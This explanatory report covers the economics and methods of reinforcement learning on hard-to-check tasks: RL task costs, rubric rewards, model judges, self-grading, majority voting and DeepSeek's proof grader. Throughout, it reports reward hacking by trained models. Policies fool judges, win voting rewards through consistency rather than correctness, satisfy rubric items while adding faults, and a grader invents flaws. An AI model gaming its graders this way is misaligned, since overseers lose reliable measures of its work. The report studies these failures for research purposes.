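The cost of grading becomes clearer in an example. At Barber and Denain's prices, a laboratory that buys 1,000 tasks pays between $200,000 and $2 million. It then has to train on them. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the computing for one task as follows:

$$500{,}000 \text{ tokens} \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}} \times 64 \text{ attempts} \times 5 \text{ runs} = \$2{,}400$$

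One attempt at a task costs $7.50, so a group of 64 costs $480, and the laboratory uses each task in five training runs. For 1,000 tasks, computing costs $2.4 million, and the tasks themselves make up 8% to 45% of the total cost. Erdil and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to save money on tasks and then waste the computing on bad ones.

They run Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion, and several of their assumptions raise the estimate. The length of 500,000 tokens was their projection for the following year. They put the average at the time of writing at about 100,000, which gives $480 per task instead of $2,400. They also say that DeepSeek-R1 used groups of 64, but it used 16, and correcting that alone lowers the estimate from $2,400 to $600.

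The price of $15 per million tokens is what customers paid to use Grok 4, and running a model costs its owner much less. 许 reports an estimate that Anthropic keeps at least 85% of such revenue as margin. If that margin applied here, the computing for one task would cost the laboratory at most $360. Erdil and colleagues defend the higher price as an opportunity cost, since the laboratory could have sold the same computing to customers, but this holds only if customers are waiting. The argument is reasonable for Anthropic at least, which has consistently had more demand than computing to serve it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

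| Assumptions | Computing per task | Computing for 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $2,400 | $2.4 million |
| 16 attempts per group | $600 | $600,000 |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt | $480 | $480,000 |
| Running cost at an 85% margin | $360 | $360,000 |

Each row after the first changes only one assumption. In all three rows, a task at the top of Barber and Denain's range costs more than the computing spent on it, so the choice of field greatly affects the budget.

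Office tasks also need an environment, such as a website or a copy of Slack, while most mathematics problems don't. If each environment supports 200 tasks, a $20,000 website adds $100 to the price of each task, and a $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,500.

For code, laboratories can also avoid much of the price. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. At $200 to $2,000 each, that many tasks would have cost $4.9 million to $49 million. Kourabi and Patel also describe SWE-rebench, which works much like SWE-bench but has a language model write the installation instructions for each task. It produced 21,336 tasks from 450,000 proposed changes, or about one task for every 21 changes. There is no archive comparable to GitHub that contains bankers' spreadsheets with tests attached.

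### Checking as a cost

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give every task a cost to automate and a cost to verify, rather than sorting fields into checkable and uncheckable ones. Computing power and accumulated knowledge quickly reduce the cost to automate. The cost to verify falls slowly because it depends on people's time and on how long the results take to arrive. The economists argue that the first popular AI products, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, appeared where a person could check the output in seconds.

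That explains what customers bought better than it explains what reinforcement learning improved. A person can see at a glance whether a picture is the one she wanted, but training requires a score for each of millions of attempts, and paying people to score them all would be too expensive. Suppose a banker at Mercury's rate of $150 an hour needs 20 minutes to grade a spreadsheet. Each grade costs $50, so the 320 attempts that Erdil and colleagues assume for one task would cost $16,000 to grade. A $2,000 task with an automatic grader costs $6.25 per attempt, plus the small cost of running the grader.

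For a laboratory, then, a task is worth building roughly when

$$V > F + n \times c$$

where $V$ is the value it expects from training on the task, after paying for the computing, $F$ is the cost of writing the task and its grader, $n$ is the number of attempts, and $c$ is the cost of scoring one of them. Competition mathematics may have a modest $V$, but $F$ and $c$ are close to zero. Code has a high $V$ and, thanks to GitHub, often a low $F$. Office work has a high $V$ and a high $F$. An essay that needs a new human judgement for every attempt has a high $c$, which $n$ then multiplies.

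The inequality's main weakness is that it leaves out the quality of the checker. A laboratory can always reduce $c$ by accepting a worse grader. Catalini and colleagues similarly warn against using AI to verify AI, which they expect to create false confidence because the two systems share blind spots. But they also argue that AI keeps extending what people can measure, so the cost of checking in a field isn't fixed.

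### Does the money follow the cheap checks?

Someone who thinks checkability is a property of the domain can accept that laboratories chose mathematics and code, and argue that they did so because answers there were easy to check. On this view, the founder who told Barber and Denain that laboratories favour "what's valuable and what is quantifiable" was describing a choice that already depends on checkability. If so, laboratories spent more where checking was easier, and we can't tell whether the spending or the ease of checking made models improve most in those domains.

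This objection is right about mathematics, where the commercial motive is weak and cheap grading explains the early start. It is less convincing as a complete account, because if cheap checking were enough, laboratories would have covered every cheaply checkable task by now, and Karpathy doubts that they have. In the inequality, the field influences $F$ and $c$, while $V$ depends on what a laboratory wants, so the decision depends on both the field and the laboratory.

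Two further complications make the record harder to interpret. First, Barber and Denain explain the demand for coding tasks partly by the improvement that laboratories had already seen from training on them, so some of the spending is a result of progress. Second, suppliers can influence how people measure progress. AI Engineer (2026), in its account of a talk, describes suppliers who collect tasks on which a model's answer differs from an expert's, publish them as a difficult benchmark, and then sell the data for improving on it. A rising score on such a benchmark may reflect how the supplier selected the tasks more than what real work requires.

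The best way to separate the accounts is to compare laboratories on the same field, which is equally checkable for all of them. Such comparisons are becoming possible. Scale AI's executive told Kantrowitz that some laboratories now concentrate on coding, others on businesses and others perhaps on consumers, and that their models differ more than they did a year earlier. If the laboratory that spends most on accounting gets the best accounting model, investment matters. The intrinsic account gains support if every laboratory's model is strongest in the same fields, regardless of what the laboratory buys.

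Epoch's indexes already provide a little evidence of this sort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra in software engineering, while Astra holds the record in mathematics. One would expect this from Anthropic's focus on code, but the lead is small, and the models differ in many other ways.

Another test is whether a small company can improve a model quickly by building a good checker for a task that the large laboratories ignore. If it can, models lagged at that task because the laboratories had neglected it. Karpathy expects this to work, and advised founders to train their own models on such tasks. If the model didn't improve despite an accurate checker and plenty of varied tasks, that would count against both main explanations and suggest that the model lacked something from pretraining.

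The investment account would be weakened if laboratories spent heavily for years on a valuable field and their models hardly improved at it. The intrinsic account would be weakened if models improved as much per dollar in a field previously considered hard to check as they did in code. Both tests require someone to record beforehand how much it costs to score an attempt in the field and how often the score is wrong. Otherwise, defenders of the intrinsic account could say that any field where models improved had been checkable all along, and defenders of the investment account could say that any field where they didn't needed a bigger budget. Laboratories have these figures, but they also have commercial reasons to keep them private.

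## How does a rubric turn expert judgement into a reward?

Paying experts to grade every attempt is too expensive for reinforcement learning. A rubric lowers this cost because the expert works only once per task, before training, listing what a good response should contain and which faults it should avoid. A language model then marks every attempt against the list. Developers use this method for medical advice, legal analysis and research reports, where there is no single right answer for a program to check against.

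The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational testing. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple formula for using rubrics as a training reward and tests it in medicine and science. Most of the team works at Scale AI, a data supplier, and so has a commercial interest in the method.

### From a list of criteria to one number

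One of their training questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Turning this judgement into a reward takes four steps.

1. Someone writes the criteria. Here GPT-4o wrote seven, working from the question and the reference answer. Two are essential: applying the formula correctly and recommending about 150 mEq. Three are important, such as explaining why the patient should get only part of the full amount. One is optional, and one is a "pitfall", which is to give the full amount without mentioning the risk.
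2. Each criterion gets a weight. Gunjal and colleagues set these by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.
3. A model judge, GPT-4o-mini, reads the response and marks each criterion as met or not met.
4. A program combines the marks into a reward.

The formula for the last step is a weighted average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

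Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric lists three items to include, with weights 5, 3 and 2, and one fault with weight −4. Gunjal and colleagues phrase each fault as something to avoid, so the −4 for committing it becomes +4 for avoiding it, and the weights add up to 14. A response that includes the first and third items and avoids the fault scores (5 + 2 + 4)/14 = 11/14, or 0.79. A response that includes the same two items but commits the fault scores 7/14, or 0.50.

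Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, keep the negative weight and divide by the positive weights only. The same two responses then score 7/10 and 3/10, and a response that commits the fault and meets none of the positive criteria scores −4/10. The choice between the two scales has no effect on training with GRPO because, for any one question, each scale is a stretched and shifted version of the other, and the advantage formula removes both the stretch and the shift.

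An answer check is a rubric with a single criterion. If that criterion is "the final answer matches the key" and its weight is 1, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, as in RLVR for mathematics. The two kinds of reward share a formula but can differ in reliability, because a program decides whether a mathematical answer matches the key, while a language model has to decide whether an explanation is adequate under a medical rubric.

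The weighted average also lets minor merits make up for a serious mistake. One answer to the bicarbonate question might say only to give 150 mEq over four hours. It would meet one essential criterion and avoid the pitfall, earning 1.9 of 5.3 points, or 36%. Another might apply the formula, use the patient's data correctly and recommend all 780 mEq, five times the safe dose, without a warning. It would still earn 1.7 points, or 32%. GPT-4o's instructions for writing rubrics described a response that misses an essential point as invalid, but the weighted average doesn't enforce this. Chen and colleagues report that a later system, Rubicon, added veto mechanisms.

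Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without the formula, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. They found fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune.

### What *Rubrics as Rewards* found

The medical training set had 20,166 questions, half of them about diagnosis, and the science set had 20,625. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, both using reference answers. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, trained with GRPO for 300 steps with 16 responses per question.

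For comparison, the team trained the same model on scores from 1 to 10 that the judge gave without a rubric, either with or without seeing the reference answer. In another comparison, the team used the same four general criteria for every question, such as whether the answer was concise and free of errors.

For medicine, the team tested models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. For science, it used GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test. The best rubric-trained models beat those trained on scores the judge gave without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 26% would count as 30%. The four general criteria did worse than criteria written for each question.

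The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is more convincing because that benchmark has an answer key. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini scored the responses, and it had also supplied the rewards in training. A model that had learned to get high scores from GPT-4o-mini in particular would therefore do well on HealthBench too, even though the physicians' criteria differed from those used in training.

Another experiment separates the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

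| Reward in training | Reference answer available? | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, no rubric | No | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, no rubric | Yes | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric | No | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric | Yes | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | Not applicable | 34.8% |

The reference answer alone added 7.8 points and the rubric alone added 8.1, but together they added only 12.0, so their benefits partly overlap. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest task-specific rubrics outperformed the judge's score with a reference answer by 0.3 points, a lead they describe as significant.

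The weights seemed to matter little. With all the criteria and their importance labels, the model scored 37.2%. It scored 38.8% without the labels, 37.2% without the pitfalls, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls added nothing because writing a useful one requires predicting which mistakes a model will make. The paper also reports 35.9% for what appears to be the same full set-up, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

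### Can a model write the criteria?

In these experiments, rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer did as well as physicians' rubrics. Some of the expertise still came from clinicians, who had vetted most of HealthBench's ideal answers, and the model turned such answers into rubrics. When six models wrote rubrics without seeing the answers, the policies trained on them scored between 31.1% and 34.2%. Giving o3-mini the answers raised the score of the policy trained on its rubrics from 32.4% to 35.9%, a larger gain than switching to any of the other models produced.

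Chen and colleagues describe less encouraging results from elsewhere. On RubricBench, a set of 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy by 27% on average. The models' rubrics concentrated on surface features such as format and length and omitted unstated requirements such as safety limits. In another experiment, GPT-4o picked the better response 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with simple model-written rubrics.

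These findings are compatible with those of Gunjal and colleagues if a rubric's quality depends mostly on the reference answer. A model can break a good answer into parts more easily than it can work out what a good answer needs. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a method that compares several drafts, fills gaps and removes misleading criteria. Its developers still recommend that human experts review every rubric, though they say this takes far less time than writing one.

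### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves. Once every attempt in a group meets a criterion, that criterion raises all the rewards equally and no longer affects the advantages. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria when this happens.

The most informative test of changing rubrics is DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long reports with citations. Writing a rubric for such a report requires knowing what the report should have found. Shao and colleagues therefore ran a search on each question first and gave the results to GPT-4.1, which wrote the criteria.

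During training, GPT-4.1 also saw the policy's attempts side by side and proposed new criteria. Some rewarded useful facts that only certain attempts had found, and others penalised bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to make the citations look accurate. A program then discarded any criterion on which all the attempts got the same mark and kept those on which marks varied most. Shao and colleagues try to make checking easier than doing by letting the rubric writer compare attempts, which gives it information that the policy did not have when it wrote each one.

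The model averaged 53.9 points on four tests of long answers after training on examples from GPT-5. After reinforcement learning, it averaged 65.6, about level with OpenAI's much more expensive Deep Research at 64.9. The run took 27,000 GPU hours.

Controlled comparisons show how much each part contributed. In short runs of 500 steps with fixed rubrics, the average score across four tests rose from 54.7 to 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, to 55.6 with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from memory, and to 56.7 with rubrics based on a search. Almost all of the gain from search-based rubrics came from one test, on summarising scientific literature, where the score rose from 73.4 to 82.8. The training questions in these runs came from a collection of the same kind. On the other three tests, scores barely moved or fell.

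Letting the rubrics change during a longer run raised scores by as much as two more points, and the advantage grew as training continued. Both fixed and changing rubrics beat random rewards. The team also replaced the GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, as both rubric writer and judge. The gain after 1,000 steps fell from 5.7 points to 4.4, so most of the improvement did not depend on a stronger model's judgement.

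All four of those tests use rubrics for at least part of the score. Shao and colleagues also tested the model on three sets of short questions with known answers, which the reinforcement learning had not covered. The average score on these rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The gain was smaller than on long reports, but it suggests that the model became better at finding facts as well as at satisfying rubrics.

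*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) builds training tasks for research reports by first arranging linked pieces of evidence in a tree, then deriving the rubric's criteria from the tree.

### Combining rubrics with answer keys

Medicine has exam questions with answer keys and conversations without them, so researchers can compare the two directly. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) trained a medical model on 10,000 multiple-choice questions with an answer check, on 10,000 open-ended clinical tasks with rubrics, or on both sets together.

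| Training reward | HealthBench (conversations) | Medbullets (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.2% | 64.5% |
| Rubric only | 63.7% | 44.8% |
| Both | 65.4% | 64.0% |

The model scored 22.1% on HealthBench before this training, so 10,000 exam questions hardly improved its conversations. Rubric training greatly improved them but left the model almost 20 points behind on the exam. The combined run used twice as much data, which may explain its small lead on HealthBench. Extra data of the same kind is unlikely to explain why it did well on both tests, since each type of training alone had done little for the other type's test.

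An answer key for medical exams does not make medical advice checkable, even though exams and advice draw on much of the same knowledge. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) similarly found that training on mathematics and chat together kept the gains in mathematics and added most of the gains in chat, though it scored chat with a learned reward model instead of rubrics.

Developers can also combine the two kinds of check in one rubric. According to Chen and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sends each criterion to either a program or a model judge, whichever suits it. For the bicarbonate question, a program could look for the dose, and the judge could decide whether the explanation was adequate. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared such combinations and got the best and most stable results by combining a rubric,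 an overall score and program checks. However, it measured those results on a test of instructions that programs can verify, which favours adding program checks.

### What a rubric costs

For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. Chen and colleagues report that the criteria in ResearchRubrics, a benchmark for research reports, took more than 2,800 hours of human work. There are about 2,600 of them, so each took over an hour. ExpertLongBench, which covers long professional documents, took more than ten hours of expert time per task.

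At the $150 an hour that OpenAI paid former bankers, ten hours of work cost $1,500, which is within the range that laboratories pay for a task with its grader. Spread over 320 attempts, that is about $4.70 per attempt, compared with $50 for a banker to spend 20 minutes grading one. The judge's computing costs extra. If it marks 7.5 criteria separately for 16 responses, it gives 120 verdicts each time the policy practises one question. The saving from a rubric depends on using each task many times, because the expert is paid per task rather than per attempt.

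### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric can miss qualities that experts recognise when they compare two whole documents. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* on 30 commercial law tasks. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write three versions of each document, each at a different level of quality. Practising attorneys then either scored documents against rubrics written by other legal experts or picked the better of two documents.

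The attorneys' choices between pairs had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Their rubric scores had an average correlation of 0.150 and took more than twice as long. The gap was much smaller for individual judgements. Pairwise choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time. Much of the advantage in the correlations therefore came from combining many judgements.

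*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, objects that the prompts made each document better or worse in every respect, whereas real answers more often differ in which issues they cover, which rubrics capture well. It also objects that nobody had tested these rubrics against graded answers. Both objections are fair, but a good rubric should also give a lower score to a document that is worse in every respect, and these rubrics barely lowered the scores of such documents.

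*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that rubrics caught medical errors best when a criterion directly addressed the incorrect fact. A broader criterion, such as "the treatment is appropriate", covers more errors, but the judge needs enough medical knowledge to recognise them. Specific criteria are easier to mark, but they miss errors their writer did not foresee.

Rubrics also fail to distinguish between the best responses. Two responses that meet every criterion get the same full score, even if an expert would much prefer one. More criteria would help, but Chen and colleagues cite a proof that the scores from any fixed, finite list are uncorrelated with some true measure of quality. This means no list can work for every task, though a careful list for one medical question may still work.

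### Checking a part or the whole

A rubric covers only part of a response's quality, but that alone is no reason to expect it to fail. Answer keys cover only the final answer to a problem, and training on them has still greatly improved models' mathematical ability, because a model rarely gets hard problems right repeatedly without reasoning well.

A rubric reward's reliability depends on how closely the checked part of a response tracks the rest. It is much easier for a model to mention all the recommended points in a medical answer and then add a dangerous one than to reach the right answer to a difficult equation by bad reasoning. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) measured this effect and found that standard rubric training raised the share of "contains this" criteria that responses met by 15.0 percentage points but lowered the share of "avoids this" criteria they met by 3.2 points.

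On this evidence, a rubric makes part of the quality of work in a domain checkable, and more expert time can enlarge that part. Improving that part may not improve the work as a whole. This depends on the domain and needs a separate test. In one such test, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that model judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training.

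## Can a model's own verdict serve as the reward?

A person or a model still has to write a rubric's criteria for every task. Developers can instead use a model's verdict directly as the reward. The verdict might be that an answer matches a reference, that one story is better than another, or that a proof has a gap. In the extreme case, the policy grades its own answers and people supply only the problems.

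| Method | What goes in | What comes out as the reward | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with a reference | Question, response and reference answer | Match or no match | Problems and, usually, reference answers |
| Answer probability | The policy's reasoning and the reference answer | How probable the policy finds the reference | The same |
| Pairwise comparison | Question and two responses | Average score over many comparisons | Prompts, and the preferences the judge learned in earlier training |
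| Reasoning model as judge | Question and response | A verdict after written reasoning | Problems, and often labelled examples for training the judge |
| Majority vote | Many answers to one question | Agreement with the most common answer | Problems with short answers |
| Proof grader | Problem, proof and a general marking scale | 0, 0.5 or 1 | Problems and expert-marked proofs |

### Comparing an answer with a reference

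Rule-based checkers often reject right answers because of how they are written. A language model can recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same answer without a rule for it. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how much this helps in training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems, once with rules alone and once with a hybrid checker, in which a small language model reviewed every answer the rules had rejected. The average score on six mathematics tests rose from 41.0% to 55.0% with the rules and to 57.3% with the hybrid. Training with the hybrid took about a quarter longer. On general science questions, where the rules rejected more than half of the right answers, the hybrid led by 3.6 points.

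So crude rules brought most of the gain for competition mathematics. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied problems whose answers rules handle much worse. They built Principia, a collection of 248,748 graduate-level mathematics and physics problems whose answers are equations, matrices, sets and similar objects. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on either Principia or DeepScaleR, with three different checkers. The scores below are averages over eight tests.

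| Checker used in training | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Rules | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| Small model trained to compare answers | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The choice of checker determined the outcome of training for complex answers but hardly affected it for competition answers. The small verifier had agreed with human labels on 83% of a set of difficult answers, yet the model trained with it ended up worse than it started. A checker's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work as a reward.

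The large judge made it possible to train on problems with complex answers, but this improved the model only slightly more than training on problems with numerical answers. Aggarwal and colleagues generated both kinds of question on the same topics. Training on numerical answers gave an average score of 31.2%, compared with 31.8% for complex answers. Even on the tests that require complex answers, the scores were close, at 27.3% and 29.7%. So the habit of training only on easily checked answers may have limited models less than one would expect, at least in mathematics.

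Principia uses model-generated problems and reference answers. The team accepted an answer as the reference if at least five of eight generated answers agreed on it. This makes reference answers easy to produce, but if most of the eight attempts make the same mistake, the wrong answer goes into the answer key.

### Using the policy's own probabilities

With a reference answer available, a developer can also do without a judge. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the training program can let the policy write its reasoning and then calculate how probable the policy finds the reference answer at that point. This probability is the reward:

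$$r = \pi(a^{*} \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ is the policy's reasoning, $a^{*}$ is the reference answer and $\pi$ is the policy. If the policy gives the reference answer a probability of 60% after its reasoning, the reward is 0.6. An exact-match checker would give the same reward on average if the policy sampled many answers after that reasoning, so using the probability makes the reward less noisy. It also helps with hard questions, because the probabilities still differ between attempts when every attempt in a group fails an exact match.

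However, this method is sensitive to wording. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so ten tokens at 90% each give only 0.35, while a single token at 90% gives 0.9. Averaging over the tokens corrects for length, but it doesn't help a policy that would have written "a leaking mitral valve" when the reference is "mitral regurgitation". The method therefore suits short answers with one natural wording and is of little use for essays, where the reference is only one of many good responses.

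### Judging without a reference

For creative writing, a judge can compare responses. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only the differences between rewards within a group affect training. Aggarwal and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, as both policy and judge on 1,000 prompts from real conversations. The judge read two responses at a time and gave each a score from 0 to 10. It judged every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour a response for its position. A group of 8 responses has 28 pairs, so it required 56 judgements. Each response's reward was its average score.

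On the creative-writing part of a standard chat benchmark, the policy's score rose from 6.9% to 14.7%. Scoring each response separately, rather than comparing responses, gave 12.4%. The margins of error are one to two points, so the advantage of comparing is uncertain. A conventional reward model, trained on human preferences, did about as well, at 15.8%. GPT-4.1 was the judge throughout, so the experiment shows that the policy's writing improved by another model's standards. Human readers might have judged it differently.

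In mathematics, the team tested a more ambitious two-stage method that it calls RLLM (reinforcement learning with a language model as reward model).

1. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, writes 16 responses to each of a set of problems, and GPT-OSS-120B labels them as right or wrong. A 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, then learns by reinforcement learning to judge such responses. It reasons in writing before each verdict and receives a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the label.
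2. The trained judge scores the policy's attempts at 3,000 new problems, with or without reference answers, and GRPO uses these scores as rewards.

The table gives the policy's average on five competition tests. It scored 35.2% before training.

| Reward | Trained on easily checked problems | Trained on problems that rules cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained reward model, no reference | 37.3% | 36.0% |
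| Rules, with reference | 39.6% | 35.7% |
| Reasoning judge, with reference | 40.9% | 43.2% |
| Reasoning judge, no reference | 41.2% | 43.4% |

The judge beat the rules by only one or two points on easily checked problems, a small difference for competitions with so few questions. On the others it led by more than seven. Surprisingly, the reference answers made no difference to the policy's final score, although they raised an untrained judge's accuracy by 16 points.

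However, the judge was almost 19 times the size of the policy and had been trained on labels from a still larger model. Some of the gain may therefore come from transferring a large model's ability to a small one, which would not help a laboratory training its best model. The judge also had to be trained on the policy's own responses. Judges trained on other models' responses led to final scores of 41.1% and 40.4%, slightly below the 41.9% obtained using the same judge with no special training.

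Whether the judge writes out its reasoning seems to matter too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies trained with judges that don't write out their reasoning kept earning higher scores from those judges while their scores from a gold-standard judge began to fall.

### Models that grade themselves

If a model can grade its own work, it doesn't need a larger model to judge it. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) tested self-grading on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is 7 × 3 − 2. A fixed copy of Qwen 2.5 7B judged the answers of the copy in training, and a program recorded whether the verdicts were right.

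The team tried four prompts for the judge. With the most explicit one, the policy improved by about 20%, the same as when a program checked the answers. With the other three, the policy found answers that fooled the judge, and its true performance suffered. The experiment showed that self-grading can match a perfect checker, and that this can depend on the wording of a prompt. It did not make a new task checkable, since a program can already check Countdown perfectly.

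In another test, the same model invented integration problems, solved them and graded its own answers. It reached 43% on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, an 8% improvement. It then stopped improving, which Simonds and colleagues attribute to not having updated the judge.

A majority vote needs no judgement of quality. The model answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the key, and every attempt that matches it receives a reward of 1. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 12 of 32 attempts and spreads the other 20 over many wrong answers. The vote picks the right answer, and the rewards are the same as those from a true answer key. But if 14 of the 32 attempts share one wrong answer, the vote picks that answer, and training makes the mistake more common.

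In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared rewards based on voting with rewards based on true answers, using a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and 32 attempts per question. On two of three training sets, voting matched the best performance from training on true answers. On DAPO, the hardest set, voting reached about 75% of that performance, then declined after 400 to 600 steps. At its best, voting roughly doubled the original model's accuracy in all three cases.

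The decline occurred because the policy could earn the full reward by being consistent instead of correct. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping early, using a small set of problems with known answers, so people still have to supply a few answers. The method also needs answers short enough for a program to tell which ones agree, so it cannot grade essays or proofs.

### Olympiad gold without formal proof

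In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had earned gold-medal scores of 35 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Contestants have to write full proofs, and both models wrote theirs in ordinary language instead of Lean. IT-Online reports that IMO coordinators officially graded DeepMind's proofs using the same criteria they apply to students. OpenAI recruited three former medallists to grade its proofs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

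The two companies described their training only in outline. In the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's Alexander Wei stressed that olympiad submissions are multi-page proofs and hard to verify. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* attributes the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, without formal verification tools. It adds that the model's output acknowledged that it could not solve the sixth problem. Jerry Tworek, also of OpenAI, said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work" (The Decoder, 2025). DeepMind's preparation was more specific to the olympiad. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* lists new reinforcement learning techniques, a collection of solutions to mathematics problems, and hints on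 how to approach olympiad questions.

None of these statements identifies what scored the proofs during training. It may have been a model judge, but a model trained mostly on final answers might also have learned to write good proofs as a by-product. The results therefore show that a model can reach this level without formal proof, but they are weaker evidence that it did so with a model's verdict as the reward.

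### How DeepSeek trained a proof grader

Four months later DeepSeek published a method in full in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that models trained on final answers often approve wrong proofs, including some with obvious flaws, so their judgments were of little use to the team at first. The team trained a separate grader in four steps.

1. It collected 17,503 problems that ask for proofs from the contest pages of Art of Problem Solving. A model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds.
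2. Mathematicians marked a sample of these proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. They used this one scale for every problem and did not write a reference solution for each.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the grader to list a proof's faults and then give a score. The reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the grader's score and s the mathematician's. A grader that gives 0.5 to a worthless proof therefore still earns half the reward.
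4. The team then trained a check on the grader. In step 3, the grader could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw. Mathematicians therefore also marked the grader's reports for accuracy, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict their marks. From then on the grader's reward was multiplied by the meta-verifier's mark, so an invented fault cost it reward.

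The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, which the grader had trained against, so the true improvement could be smaller.

The team then used the grader to train the policy that writes proofs. The policy also has to assess its own proof, and its reward combines the two:

$$R = 0.76\, s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\, m$$

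Here $s$ is the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ is the policy's own score for it, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's mark for the self-assessment. The reward is zero if the response breaks the required format. With $m = 1$, the main cases are:

| Grader's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

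A policy that cannot find a proof does better by admitting it than by bluffing, and better still by using its self-assessment to find and repair faults before it answers.

As the policy improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the grader has to improve too. At first mathematicians marked the new proofs using the grader's reports, but the team later automated the marking. The grader examines each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks each reported fault several times, with a vote deciding whether the fault is real. If the vote upholds enough of the lowest-scoring reports, the proof gets their score. If it upholds no reported fault, the proof gets a score of 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. This process entirely replaced human marking in the last two rounds of training, and spot checks found that its marks agreed well with those of experts.

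Grading a proof repeatedly helps because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. If the grader detects a subtle error in only 20% of its readings, sixteen independent readings have a 97% chance of catching it at least once. But if the grader has never learned to recognise that kind of error, all sixteen will miss it and the proof will enter the training data as correct.

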